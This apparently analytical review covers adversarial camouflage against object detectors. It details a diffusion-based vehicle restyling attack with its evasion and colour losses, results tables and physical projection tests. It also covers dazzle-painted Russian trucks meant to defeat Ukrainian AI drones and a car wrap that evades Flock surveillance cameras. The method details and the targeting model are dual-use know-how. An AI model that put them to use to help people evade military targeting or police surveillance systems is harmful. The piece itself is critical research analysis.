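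Only the scene concept could suit a vehicle that moves, because paint copied from the surrounding pixels matches only one parking space. A truck that works among fields, for example, could keep its field colours all day. But the scene concept may match the vehicle's immediate background poorly, since a car that looks like grass still stands out on an asphalt highway.

To choose the concepts, the team first had Moondream, a small model that answers questions about images, describe the type of scene in each photograph. GPT-4o merged the descriptions into five types, and Moondream listed the objects in each photograph. For each type of scene, the team picked a common object, generated a picture of it with Stable Diffusion and cut the object out. A car in farmland is therefore styled to look like a generated picture of a field rather than the real field beside it.

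### Restyling first, then attacking

The editor combines Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a ControlNet, an add-on network that makes a diffusion model follow an input image as well as a prompt. The team trained the ControlNet on thousands of photographs, so editing a new photograph takes about seven seconds and needs no further optimisation.

The restyling stage uses no detector. A structure loss preserves the vehicle's pattern of light and dark, which shows where the roof, windows and bonnet are. Without this loss, the vehicles were badly distorted. A style loss compares the vehicle with the reference area using the diffusion model's internal features. When the reference is the surrounding pixels, a background loss also trains the editor to reproduce those surroundings, which helps it learn what the vehicle should look like.

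The attack stage keeps these losses and adds an evasion loss:

evasion loss = −log( probability that the detector assigns to "background" )

Lowering this loss pushes the detector towards classifying the vehicle as empty ground.

The team noticed that the attack could shift the vehicle's colour slightly while the style loss hardly changed. They closed this gap with a colour loss in LAB, a colour space that separates lightness (L) from a green-to-red channel (A) and a blue-to-yellow channel (B):

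colour loss = mean over vehicle pixels of (change in A)² + (change in B)²

The change is measured from what the restyling stage alone would produce. This loss ignores lightness, but the structure loss penalises changes in lightness. The attack can therefore use only the small deviations in colour, lightness and texture that the penalties allow. For aerial photographs, Faster R-CNN and surrounding pixels, the weights were 10 for structure, 7.5 each for style and colour, and 1 each for background and evasion. The team found that weighting the other losses more heavily than evasion helped preserve appearance and still gave a strong attack.

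Training everything at once worked less well. Early in training, the editor often produces something arbitrary where the vehicle should be. The detector then finds no vehicle, so the evasion loss is low even though nothing has been camouflaged. First training the editor to draw a recognisable vehicle avoids this problem.

### How much blending achieves without the attack

The aerial photographs come from LINZ, a dataset that Fang, Jeon and colleagues made from pictures of Selwyn, New Zealand, taken in December 2012 (*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, 2025). Each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, and each image is a 112-pixel (14-metre) square crop. At this resolution a car is about 40 pixels long and 16 wide, according to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026).

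LINZ labels mark only the centre of each car. Fang and colleagues calculate AP50 by drawing a square of fixed size around that point, and a detection counts if its own centre falls within about 12 pixels, or 1.5 metres, of the labelled centre. The score depends mainly on whether the detector located the car and hardly at all on how well it judged the car's size, so it measures evasion better than AP50 usually does.

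The ground-level photographs come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday pictures, and include boats as well as road vehicles. The team attacked Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, a detector built on a vision transformer. The table shows AP50 in percent. "Restyled only" means that the editor was not trained against a detector, and the last column shows the share of the total fall in AP50 that came from restyling alone.

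| Photographs and detector | Reference | Unedited | Restyled only | Restyled and attacked | Restyling's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial, Faster R-CNN | Surrounding pixels | 98.3 | 92.4 | 18.3 | 7% |
| Aerial, Faster R-CNN | Scene concept | 98.3 | 77.2 | 27.5 | 30% |
| Aerial, ViTDet | Surrounding pixels | 97.8 | 85.2 | 13.7 | 15% |
| Aerial, ViTDet | Scene concept | 97.8 | 52.9 | 11.1 | 52% |
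| Ground, Faster R-CNN | Surrounding pixels | 85.6 | 67.2 | 15.0 | 26% |
| Ground, Faster R-CNN | Scene concept | 85.6 | 65.1 | 16.6 | 30% |
| Ground, ViTDet | Surrounding pixels | 91.4 | 73.6 | 19.2 | 25% |
| Ground, ViTDet | Scene concept | 91.4 | 72.1 | 12.5 | 24% |

On average, restyling alone accounts for about a quarter of the fall in AP, and the attack adds the rest. Faster R-CNN still easily detects cars that closely match the ground around them, with an AP of 92.4%. Imitating a scene concept lowers AP further, although the match with the immediate background is presumably worse. Perhaps the detectors' training data included many grey cars on grey tarmac but very few cars that looked like houses or trees.

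The restyled-only scores come from an appendix table with labelling errors. It lists the final aerial scores under COCO and the final ground-level scores under LINZ, and it also swaps the two final aerial scores for Faster R-CNN. The final scores above follow the main results, which agree with two other tables. The restyled-only scores seem to be under the right datasets, because if 92.4% were a COCO score, it would be higher than Faster R-CNN's score on unedited COCO photographs. But the 92.4% and 77.2% could be swapped, in which case restyling's shares would be 26% for surrounding pixels and 8% for the scene concept. ViTDet's scores support the printed order, since the scene concept also lowered its AP more than surrounding pixels did.

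Restyling might reduce detection more in regions where the detector was not trained. These detectors were nearly perfect on unedited aerial photographs, partly because every test image contained a car. Only 2,629 of the 438,189 images in the full LINZ test set contain one, and the rest create many more chances for false alarms. When Fang and colleagues trained four detectors on LINZ and tested them on images from Utah, AP50 was only 53% to 63%. In the earlier overhead study with two renderers, mild patterns also reduced detection far more when the images were unlike the detectors' training data.

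### What the matching style can have cost

The team reports no AP for an attack without the style and colour losses, so the share of the attack's effect that remains with them can't be calculated exactly. But AP can't fall below zero, which sets a minimum for that share. With surrounding pixels, the full attack lowered Faster R-CNN's AP on aerial photographs by 80.0 points out of a possible 98.3, so it kept at least 81% of the effect of any attack without those losses. The same calculation gives minimums of 72% for the scene concept and 79% to 89% for the other six rows of the table.

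This is a small drop in evasion compared with many of the earlier results, but it reflects only the effect of satisfying these particular loss functions. The attack may also have made the vehicles match their surroundings less well than restyling alone did. The team acknowledges visible differences between some finished vehicles and their reference areas, and attributes them to interactions between the structure and style losses. Nobody compared people's reactions to the same vehicle before and after the attack stage, which would show how much the attack weakened the match.

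A vehicle can also evade detectors without matching its surroundings. The team repeated the test with other scene concepts, some of them odd, such as a car park for vehicles in farmland. Across all five types of aerial scene, the change lowered AP from 27.5% to 24.8% for Faster R-CNN and raised it from 11.1% to 14.5% for ViTDet. If the attack works about as well when a car in a field imitates tarmac, a low AP is not evidence that the car blends in.

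In the image-editing study, restyling every vehicle without the attack serves as a control, and most of the attack's effect remains after accounting for it. The control explained much more of the apparent success in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, where Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs and compared each with a control of the same size. Against detectors, most of the raw success came from having any object on the roof. After they subtracted the control's success rate, the net rate was no higher than 0.026 for any detector.

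Using a newer image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, did not reliably strengthen the attack. On aerial photographs with surrounding pixels, AP fell a little further, to 17.0% for Faster R-CNN and 8.8% for ViTDet. On ground-level photographs with scene concepts, AP rose from 16.6% to 27.9% for Faster R-CNN and from 12.5% to 29.7% for ViTDet. This is a clearly weaker attack, although the team calls the two versions comparable.

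### Unseen detectors and multimodal models

The team also tested the edits on models that they had not trained the editor to fool. Two of these, Moondream2 and InternVL3, are multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. Moondream had helped to choose the scene concepts, but the attack stage did not use it. The table gives AP50 for the detectors and, for the two language models, the percentage of correct answers about whether a vehicle was present. Each score is an average over the two kinds of reference.

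| Photographs | Edits made against | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | Multimodal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | Unedited | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| Aerial | Faster R-CNN | 22.9 | 33.7 | 32.3 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Aerial | ViTDet | 11.4 | 12.4 | 38.6 | 25.2 | 11.3 |
| Ground | Unedited | 85.6 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 87.5 |
| Ground | Faster R-CNN | 15.8 | 40.0 | 30.2 | 39.0 | 31.8 |
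| Ground | ViTDet | 38.5 | 15.9 | 34.4 | 39.6 | 33.0 |

The edits transfer strongly between detectors. On aerial photographs, edits made against ViTDet hid cars from Faster R-CNN even better than edits made against Faster R-CNN itself. An attack that exploited the quirks of one detector would work less well on another, so these edits seem to remove something all the models use to recognise a car.

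The multimodal models failed to report a vehicle in almost nine out of ten edited aerial photographs. The cars may be camouflaged well enough that people would miss them too, or the editing may have spoiled the picture and left an obvious car-shaped smudge. The team used structural similarity (SSIM) to check that the vehicles kept their shape, but on aerial photographs every restyling method scored between 0.959 and 0.972, including AdvCam, which hardly affected the detectors. SSIM is more informative at ground level, where the new method scored about 0.84 and the other methods between 0.65 and 0.69.

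The high score on unedited photographs is also weak evidence that the models can detect vehicles, because every test photograph contains one and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Fang and colleagues had found that models of the kind tested were poor at judging whether aerial images contain cars. The fall to 11% is still informative, because the edits evidently changed the models' answers.

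Fine detail may explain part of the attack's effect on aerial photographs. The team enlarged the 112-pixel crops to 512 pixels for editing, so each original pixel became a block more than four pixels wide. If the detectors then received the enlarged pictures, the attack could have used details less than 3 centimetres across, which a real camera at this resolution would blur away. Shrestha and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering out texture too fine for the camera to record. The editing team tested a denoising filter only on the ground-level photographs. It raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 15.0% to 29.8% with surrounding pixels, so most of the attack's effect remained.

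### A retest of AdvCam and the GAN patch

AdvCam, which transfers a texture from a reference photograph, originally attacked only image classifiers. The team adapted both AdvCam and Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to keep attacked images realistic, to attack detectors. They also tested two methods that add noise and two that add a patch, including the GAN method that produced the dog patch. Scores are AP50 in percent, and for methods that use a reference, they are averaged over the two kinds of reference.

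| Method | Faster R-CNN, aerial | Faster R-CNN, ground | ViTDet, aerial | ViTDet, ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.3 | 85.6 | 97.8 | 91.4 |
| TOG (noise) | 83.5 | 72.5 | 82.8 | 80.0 |
| DiffAttack (noise) | 98.0 | 77.7 | 97.5 | 83.2 |
| GAN patch | 89.2 | 75.4 | 88.6 | 87.1 |
| BadPatch (diffusion patch) | 96.5 | 73.8 | 88.7 | 84.4 |
| AdvCam | 89.6 | 65.6 | 82.5 | 69.4 |
| Diff-PGD | 69.8 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 68.5 |
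| New editor, restyled only | 84.8 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 72.9 |
| New editor, with attack | 22.9 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 15.9 |

AdvCam's complete attack did no better overall than the new editor's restyling alone. It was weaker on aerial photographs and only slightly stronger at ground level, even though it optimised each picture against the detector for 1,000 steps. Most of AdvCam's effect here may therefore have come from simply changing the vehicle's texture, rather than from the optimisation.

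But the team set up all the rival methods themselves, and some of the results look too weak. TOG had full access to the detector and could change each pixel by up to 100 of 255 brightness levels, yet it lowered AP only from 98.3% to 83.5%. An attack with that much freedom would normally lower AP far more. AdvCam and Diff-PGD also accept only square reference patches, which limited what they could copy.

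The GAN patch had two further disadvantages. It had to fit inside the vehicle, so on a car 40 by 16 pixels, a square patch could be at most 16 pixels wide. That covers 40% of the car and leaves little room for a recognisable picture. The team also used one patch for all the photographs, whereas the editor made a new design for each. An attacker with a real car needs one pattern that always works, so in this respect the patch was a more realistic test than the edits.

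### What people were asked about the edits

To test stealth, the team showed people a photograph, a reference area and three edited versions, and asked which vehicle best matched the reference. When the reference was the surrounding pixels, people chose the new method 53.1% of the time, Diff-PGD 36.5% and AdvCam 10.4%. When the reference was scene concepts, the shares were 85.3%, 11.7% and 3.0%. On the aerial photographs alone, people chose the new method and Diff-PGD about equally often when the reference was the surrounding pixels.

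These answers show which vehicle looked most like the reference, but not whether anyone would overlook it. The participants never had to search, because a box in the example picture marked the vehicle. They also had to choose one of the three even if all looked strange. And with scene concepts, a good match could make a car more noticeable, since a car that looks like a tree may stand out in a car park.

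In another survey, people picked the vehicle that looked most natural in the scene. They chose the full method's vehicle 71.4% of the time on aerial photographs and 94.6% at ground level. The alternatives came from versions of the same attack without the style loss, without the background loss or with only a single stage, so the results are good evidence that those parts of the method improve appearance. However, the choices didn't include an ordinary car or one that the editor had restyled without attacking, so the survey didn't measure how natural the full method's vehicles looked in absolute terms.

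The team could easily run a search test with the material it already has. People could search aerial photographs for cars without being told where to look, with each photograph containing an unedited car, a restyled one, an attacked one or none.

### From an edited photograph to a painted vehicle

The method edits each photograph separately, so the experiments don't produce a paint job that works from several sides. The aerial case is easier because an overhead camera captures mainly the roof and bonnet, but the editor still changes the finished image, not the paint. A single photograph combines a surface's colour with its shape and lighting, and the team says its method can't separate them, so it can't determine which colours to paint the vehicle. The vehicle masks also include the windows. In the earlier overhead study, keeping the windows clear reduced the unrestricted texture's effect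 by about a third.

The vehicles came closest to sharing a design when the team removed the style loss. The editor then gave them all a similar look, often with unnatural colours.

The team tested whether the camouflage still worked when a vehicle was placed against a new background. They used Photoshop to put two vehicles from each type of ground-level scene against five new backgrounds, some with different weather or seasons. According to the project page, Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 99.5% for the unedited vehicles and 38.2% for the camouflaged ones, so the scene-concept edits kept much of their effect. But the vehicles were cut-outs with their original viewing angle and lighting, both of which would change if a real vehicle were driven to a new place.

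For the physical test, the team 3D-printed a car 18 centimetres long, fixed it to a whiteboard and projected an aerial photograph over both. They photographed the result with a phone, ran the editor on that photograph and projected the edited version back onto the model. For ground-level photographs, they printed a relief of the whole scene. The room was nearly dark, and the phone was close to the projector so that it captured the image from almost the angle of projection.

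The attack succeeded in all 15 cases, nine aerial and six at ground level. But the team counted a vehicle as detected only if the detector's confidence exceeded 0.948 for aerial photographs or 0.806 for ground-level ones, the thresholds that had worked best on unattacked validation images. Confidence in the camouflaged vehicles reached about 0.55 in the aerial tests and 0.71 at ground level, so some of them could have counted as detected at a more typical threshold of 0.5. The experiment shows that the edits survive being projected and photographed again, but it didn't test paint, daylight or a second viewpoint.

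Results from a small model car can also be a poor guide to results from a real one. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a Peugeot 307 in a printed adversarial texture. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, missed at each step towards the real car.

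| Test | Normal vehicle | Camouflaged vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 13.1 | 63.3 |
| Scale model | 32.8 | 62.8 |
| Real car | 0.0 | 2.5 |

On the real car, AP50 fell by only 1.0 to 5.4 points across six detectors. The texture was at a disadvantage because Di and colleagues had optimised it for a different car and had to stretch and enlarge it to fit. They also photographed the car from a drone, and detectors labelled it a "snowboard" and a "cell phone". But Di and colleagues took only 26 drone pictures, and they report example labels without a miss rate.

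Printed patterns can work in aerial images when the attacker knows the detector. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put a patch measuring about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, which reduced YOLOv3's objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its usual value. In physical tests, the roof patch worked better than strips laid on the ground around the car, although the strips had done better in digital tests. Digital scores therefore may not show which of two attacks will work better outdoors.

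Shrestha and colleagues found no sign that their printed roof decals worked in the physical test, but they had too little data to rule out the success rate of 0.121 measured in simulation. They could conclude only that the true physical rate was probably below 0.133.

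## Dazzle-painted trucks in Ukraine and patterned car wraps

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns began to circulate on Telegram and X. Anyone watching the road would notice these trucks at once, so whoever painted them did not care how they looked to people, whereas most designers of adversarial camouflage at least claim to care.

### What the photographs show

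*Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identifies Ural and KamAZ heavy trucks painted in two patterns, fairly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres, which Dimitriu and colleagues had left plain on their simulated truck. Newdick could not tell whether the crews had painted the white over black or directly over the usual dark green. SOFX (2026) gives the location of one photographed KamAZ as unknown. The photographs therefore show that some trucks carried such paint, but not how many did or whether they drove on roads under attack.

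The paint is probably meant to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones, though this is an inference. A Russian military blogger described it that way in a photo caption, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), and outside analysts read it the same way. The timing also fits, because Ukraine had stepped up its drone strikes on supply trucks far behind the front. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report in *The Telegraph*, says these strikes quadrupled between February and May. One of the drones involved is the US-made Hornet. RFE/RL describes its reported method of attack, in which software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone flies into it without further steering. One operator could supervise several such drones at once.

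No published figures show whether the paint works. One of the Russian bloggers who reported on the paint doubted that it would affect modern algorithms. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that it would not stop his crews from burning the trucks. He gave no data, and a commander in his position would be unlikely to say otherwise. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that speeds up the development of military technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to give specifics. A useful measurement would compare how often drones hit striped and green trucks per trip, on the same roads in the same weeks.

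### A truck unlike the training images

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained to RFE/RL how the paint might work. A detector learns from many labelled pictures which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. For Russian trucks, these might include forest green paint and the "Z" symbol of the invasion. If the training pictures contain no striped trucks, De Cubber expects the stripes to affect the detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint pushes a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the training images.

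According to Fast Company (2026), the paint is meant to lower the software's confidence score, since a drone passes over anything that scores below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, a green truck scores 0.93 and a striped one scores 0.70 (these numbers are invented). The striped truck still appears in the software's output, but the drone ignores it. The drone's makers could lower the threshold to 0.65, but the software would then also flag more buses, tractors and delivery vans.

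Striped paint may be unusually effective against military detectors because their makers want them to recognise only a narrow range of vehicles. De Cubber gives the example of a detector trained on military buses, which should not generalise to school buses. Such a detector might rely more on paint than the general-purpose detectors in the published experiments do. If so, stripes could work better in Ukraine than they did in those experiments.

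They are still the best available guide and suggest a modest effect. There is no sign that anyone tested the truck stripes against a detector, let alone optimised them against one. The stripes are therefore closer to the random pattern in the CNCA experiments than to the optimised zebra texture, which lowered AP about twice as much. Unoptimised paint can even help the detector, as ordinary camouflage often did on the simulated army truck. An Infobae article, translated from *The Economist*, groups the stripes with adversarial examples such as a plastic turtle made at MIT in 2017, whose shell pattern led a classifier to label it a rifle. Both exploit the brittleness of machine vision, but the turtle's makers had searched for a pattern that would fool the classifier.

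Distance might also weaken the effect. From far enough away, a camera blurs the black and white stripes into grey, but the truck's shape and shadow remain visible.

### What dazzle did for ships

Reporters call the truck paint "dazzle" after a scheme that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines. A torpedo took minutes to arrive, so a submarine commander had to judge a ship's speed and heading through a periscope and aim at where it would be. Wilkinson's clashing shapes and painted false bow waves left the ship easy to see but were meant to make its speed and heading hard to judge.

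The wartime statistics are ambiguous. Fast Company gives them at second hand, from an Admiralty analysis of 1918:

| | Dazzle ships | Other ships |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, share of sailings | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Sank, share of ships hit | 43% | 54% |
| Struck amidships, share of ships hit | 41% | 52% |

Submarines attacked dazzle ships more often, but the dazzle ships they hit sank less often. If the same fraction of attacks hit in both groups, the share of sailings that ended in a sinking was nearly the same, at 0.63% (1.47% × 43%) for dazzle ships and 0.60% (1.12% × 54%) for the others. But these figures leave out the fraction of attacks that hit, which is what dazzle was supposed to reduce. The painted ships may also have sailed more dangerous routes.

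American figures look more favorable to dazzle, but they don't establish that it worked. The analyst Harold Van Buskirk counted 78 uncamouflaged merchant ships and 18 camouflaged ones sunk between March and November 1918. If about a fifth of the ships at sea were camouflaged, we would expect those losses even if camouflage had no effect.

Even good evidence that dazzle saved ships would give little reason to think it protects trucks. A drone corrects its course until it hits, so it does not have to predict where a truck will be in several minutes. Target-recognition software also does not rely on the visual estimates of distance and movement that naval gunners and submariners used, according to the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, as reported by Khomenko in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*.

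### Operators, thermal cameras and retraining

The most obvious objection is that people will see the trucks. Fast Company considers the scheme self-defeating because a Ukrainian operator who spots a striped truck on the video feed can attack it without any help from AI. Most combat drones still have a remote human pilot, according to the Infobae article, and Brave1 says drone strikes are "always authorized by a human".

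Newdick's partial reply is that the paint is presumably meant for the search phase, before any person is involved. If software searches a long stretch of road and alerts an operator only when it finds something, the operator may never see a truck that the software misses. Once a person is looking at the truck, the paint has already failed, so the scheme is reasonable on roads that only software is watching, and Newdick thinks it has no value elsewhere.

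Thermal cameras are a more serious problem for dazzle paint because they record heat from the engine and body. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, told France 24, in a report carried by Modern Ghana, that stripes would offer very little protection if drones mainly rely on such cameras. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the outcome would depend on how a drone combines its thermal and ordinary cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature. Thermal imaging also makes the stripes less conspicuous. An operator using a thermal camera might not even notice them, according to Defense Express, cited by Vesti.bg.

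Humphreys expects any one paint job to work only briefly, since engineers can retrain the detector on thousands of images of striped trucks. The Russians can then change the pattern, restarting the cycle. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling design may be a sign of this, but Newdick had already reported both designs by 1 June, so they may only reflect the tastes of different crews.

Who gains from the cycle depends on how much work each round takes. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, discussed the old tyres that Russia had laid on the wings of parked bombers, apparently to confuse image-matching software. According to Newdick, she said that programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time countering such tricks and gain very little once a new one appeared. But engineers don't have to wait for thousands of photographs, because, as Newdick points out,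 they can train detectors in a digital environment, where it would be easy to render a truck in any number of random stripe patterns. A detector trained this way might learn to ignore paint and rely on shape, which would end the cycle for all stripes. Newdick considers it unclear how hard that would be.

Retraining detectors on the stripes could also make the trucks easier to find. Nothing else on a battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so a drone could search for the pattern itself, and Newdick notes that a match would be "confirmed hostile by default". Marijan warns that a detector trained too aggressively on one pattern could flag a similar-looking logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. This risk is small for a pattern that is rare on civilian vehicles but would be much larger for a common one. An ordinary appearance therefore has an advantage that the published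 experiments don't measure, because the makers of a detector can't safely train it to attack things that look like road-repair trucks.

### Blue and orange trucks

Russian crews may have reached the same conclusion. According to OBOZ.UA's *Российскую военную технику массово перекрашивают в гражданские цвета* (2026), Petro Andriushchenko, head of a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupation, first noticed military trucks painted civilian blue in Mariupol in July 2026 and saw a switch to orange in August. The article also cites the partisan movement Atesh, which says that near Henichesk the Russian army passed off repainted vehicles as civilian transport to bring fuel to forward positions.

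Orange and blue are common colours for road-building machines, tankers and municipal vehicles. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* argues that drone operators must therefore spend time checking a military truck painted in these colours before they strike, or may miss it. The paint is plausible decoration, and unlike the stripes it works on people as well as on software trained to look for green trucks. It also puts the drivers of real road-repair trucks in danger.

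The motive is less certain than for the stripes. In August, Andriushchenko said the reason was unknown and offered three guesses: an autumn trend, a shortage of blue paint, and an attempt to confuse Ukrainian AI. OBOZ.UA later reported the third guess as if he had asserted it.

The effect is just as uncertain. Цензор.НЕТ's *Дронарі SIGNUM уразили замасковану російську вантажівку з боєприпасами для РСЗВ "Ураган"* reports that in September a Ukrainian drone battalion called SIGNUM published footage of its strike on an ammunition truck that the Russians had repainted in bright civilian colours. The disguise failed that time, but strike footage can't show how often it works, because it leaves out any trucks the unit took for civilian ones.

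The latest development found is a decoy tactic from November. Russian troops have set up false firing positions along the roads, with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, probably to draw drones with machine vision away from real targets. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) says no reliable data exist on how well this works either.

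### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen publicised a civilian version of the idea. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes his patterns for clothes and car wraps, which hinder surveillance software. Flock Safety is an American company whose roadside cameras record a car's number plate, make, colour and visible damage, so police can search for a car even without its plate number. Swearingen designs his patterns to lower the objectness score. If the software draws no box around the car, it creates no database entry to search.

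Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered an old Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. According to his presentation, the camera recorded the scene normally, but the software did not detect a car. To a person, the Yaris looked like a car with a strange wrap. The pattern was computed, unlike the truck stripes, and the test used a full-size car and a commercial system, which published studies rarely combine.

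But Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that the public evidence consists of one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. A single success proves little, because a wrap that worked only 5% of the time could still pass one test. It would also help to know how often the same camera misses an ordinary Yaris, or one in a loud wrap that isn't designed to fool it. Swearingen says he has tested his patterns against eleven vision models, and acknowledges that no single pattern reliably fools all of them. He sells clothing with the patterns, so he has a commercial interest in the result.

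He keeps his strongest patterns secret so that camera companies can't retrain on them, and offers buyers a "one of one" design. That may well protect the design from retraining, but it also means no other car has the same pattern. If a wrap evades each camera 90% of the time, independently, a driver who passes twenty cameras has a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of leaving no record. In the other 88% of cases, at least one picture shows a car that any witness could recognise.

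The owner may also face legal problems. Patterned wraps are legal for now, unlike obscuring a number plate, but authorities may want to ban them, according to Auto.cz's *Jde zmást dopravní kamery legálně?* (2026). In Czechia, an owner who changes a car's colour must register the change within ten days, according to Centrum.cz.

### When an ordinary appearance is worth paying for

In both cases, the value of an inconspicuous pattern depends on what the people behind the camera do. A small model shows how much. Let f be the chance that the software flags a truck, n the chance that a person watching the video notices it unaided, and a the chance that the person approves an attack after looking at it. If the two ways of finding the truck are independent, then

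chance of attack = a × (1 − (1 − f)(1 − n))

If the person sees only what the software flags, n is zero and the chance is a × f. If no person is involved, the chance is f. The numbers below are invented.

| Paint | f | n | a | Software alone | Person confirms | Person also watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain army green | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Bold stripes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
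| Evading pattern in army colours | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Evading pattern in civilian colours | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

If only software is searching for the trucks, stripes are the best choice, and a designer gains nothing by giving up some evasion for a natural look. When an operator also watches the feed throughout, stripes work no better than plain green, because the operator finds most of the trucks that the software misses. A natural-looking pattern is then worth having even if it is much weaker against the software.

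If the operator only confirms targets, blending in doesn't help, because the software has already pointed to the truck. An operator who sees an army truck in neat camouflage will approve the strike anyway, so the pattern has to give the operator a reason to refuse, as civilian orange does. Whether stripes are a mistake therefore depends on whether the operator watches the road for the whole flight or only looks when the software raises an alert. We can't tell which from Brave1's statement that a human authorises every strike.

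Police who review footage later may still notice a wrapped car that the software missed. Auto.cz observes that nobody can look through all the footage from every camera for things the software did not mark. A loud wrap may therefore suit someone who merely dislikes having every journey logged, at least as far as the cameras are concerned. It is a poor choice for anyone investigators have a reason to look for. They can watch an hour of video from one camera near the scene, and they will easily notice a car in a garish pattern. If the operator keeps the video, they can also search it later with a retrained detector.
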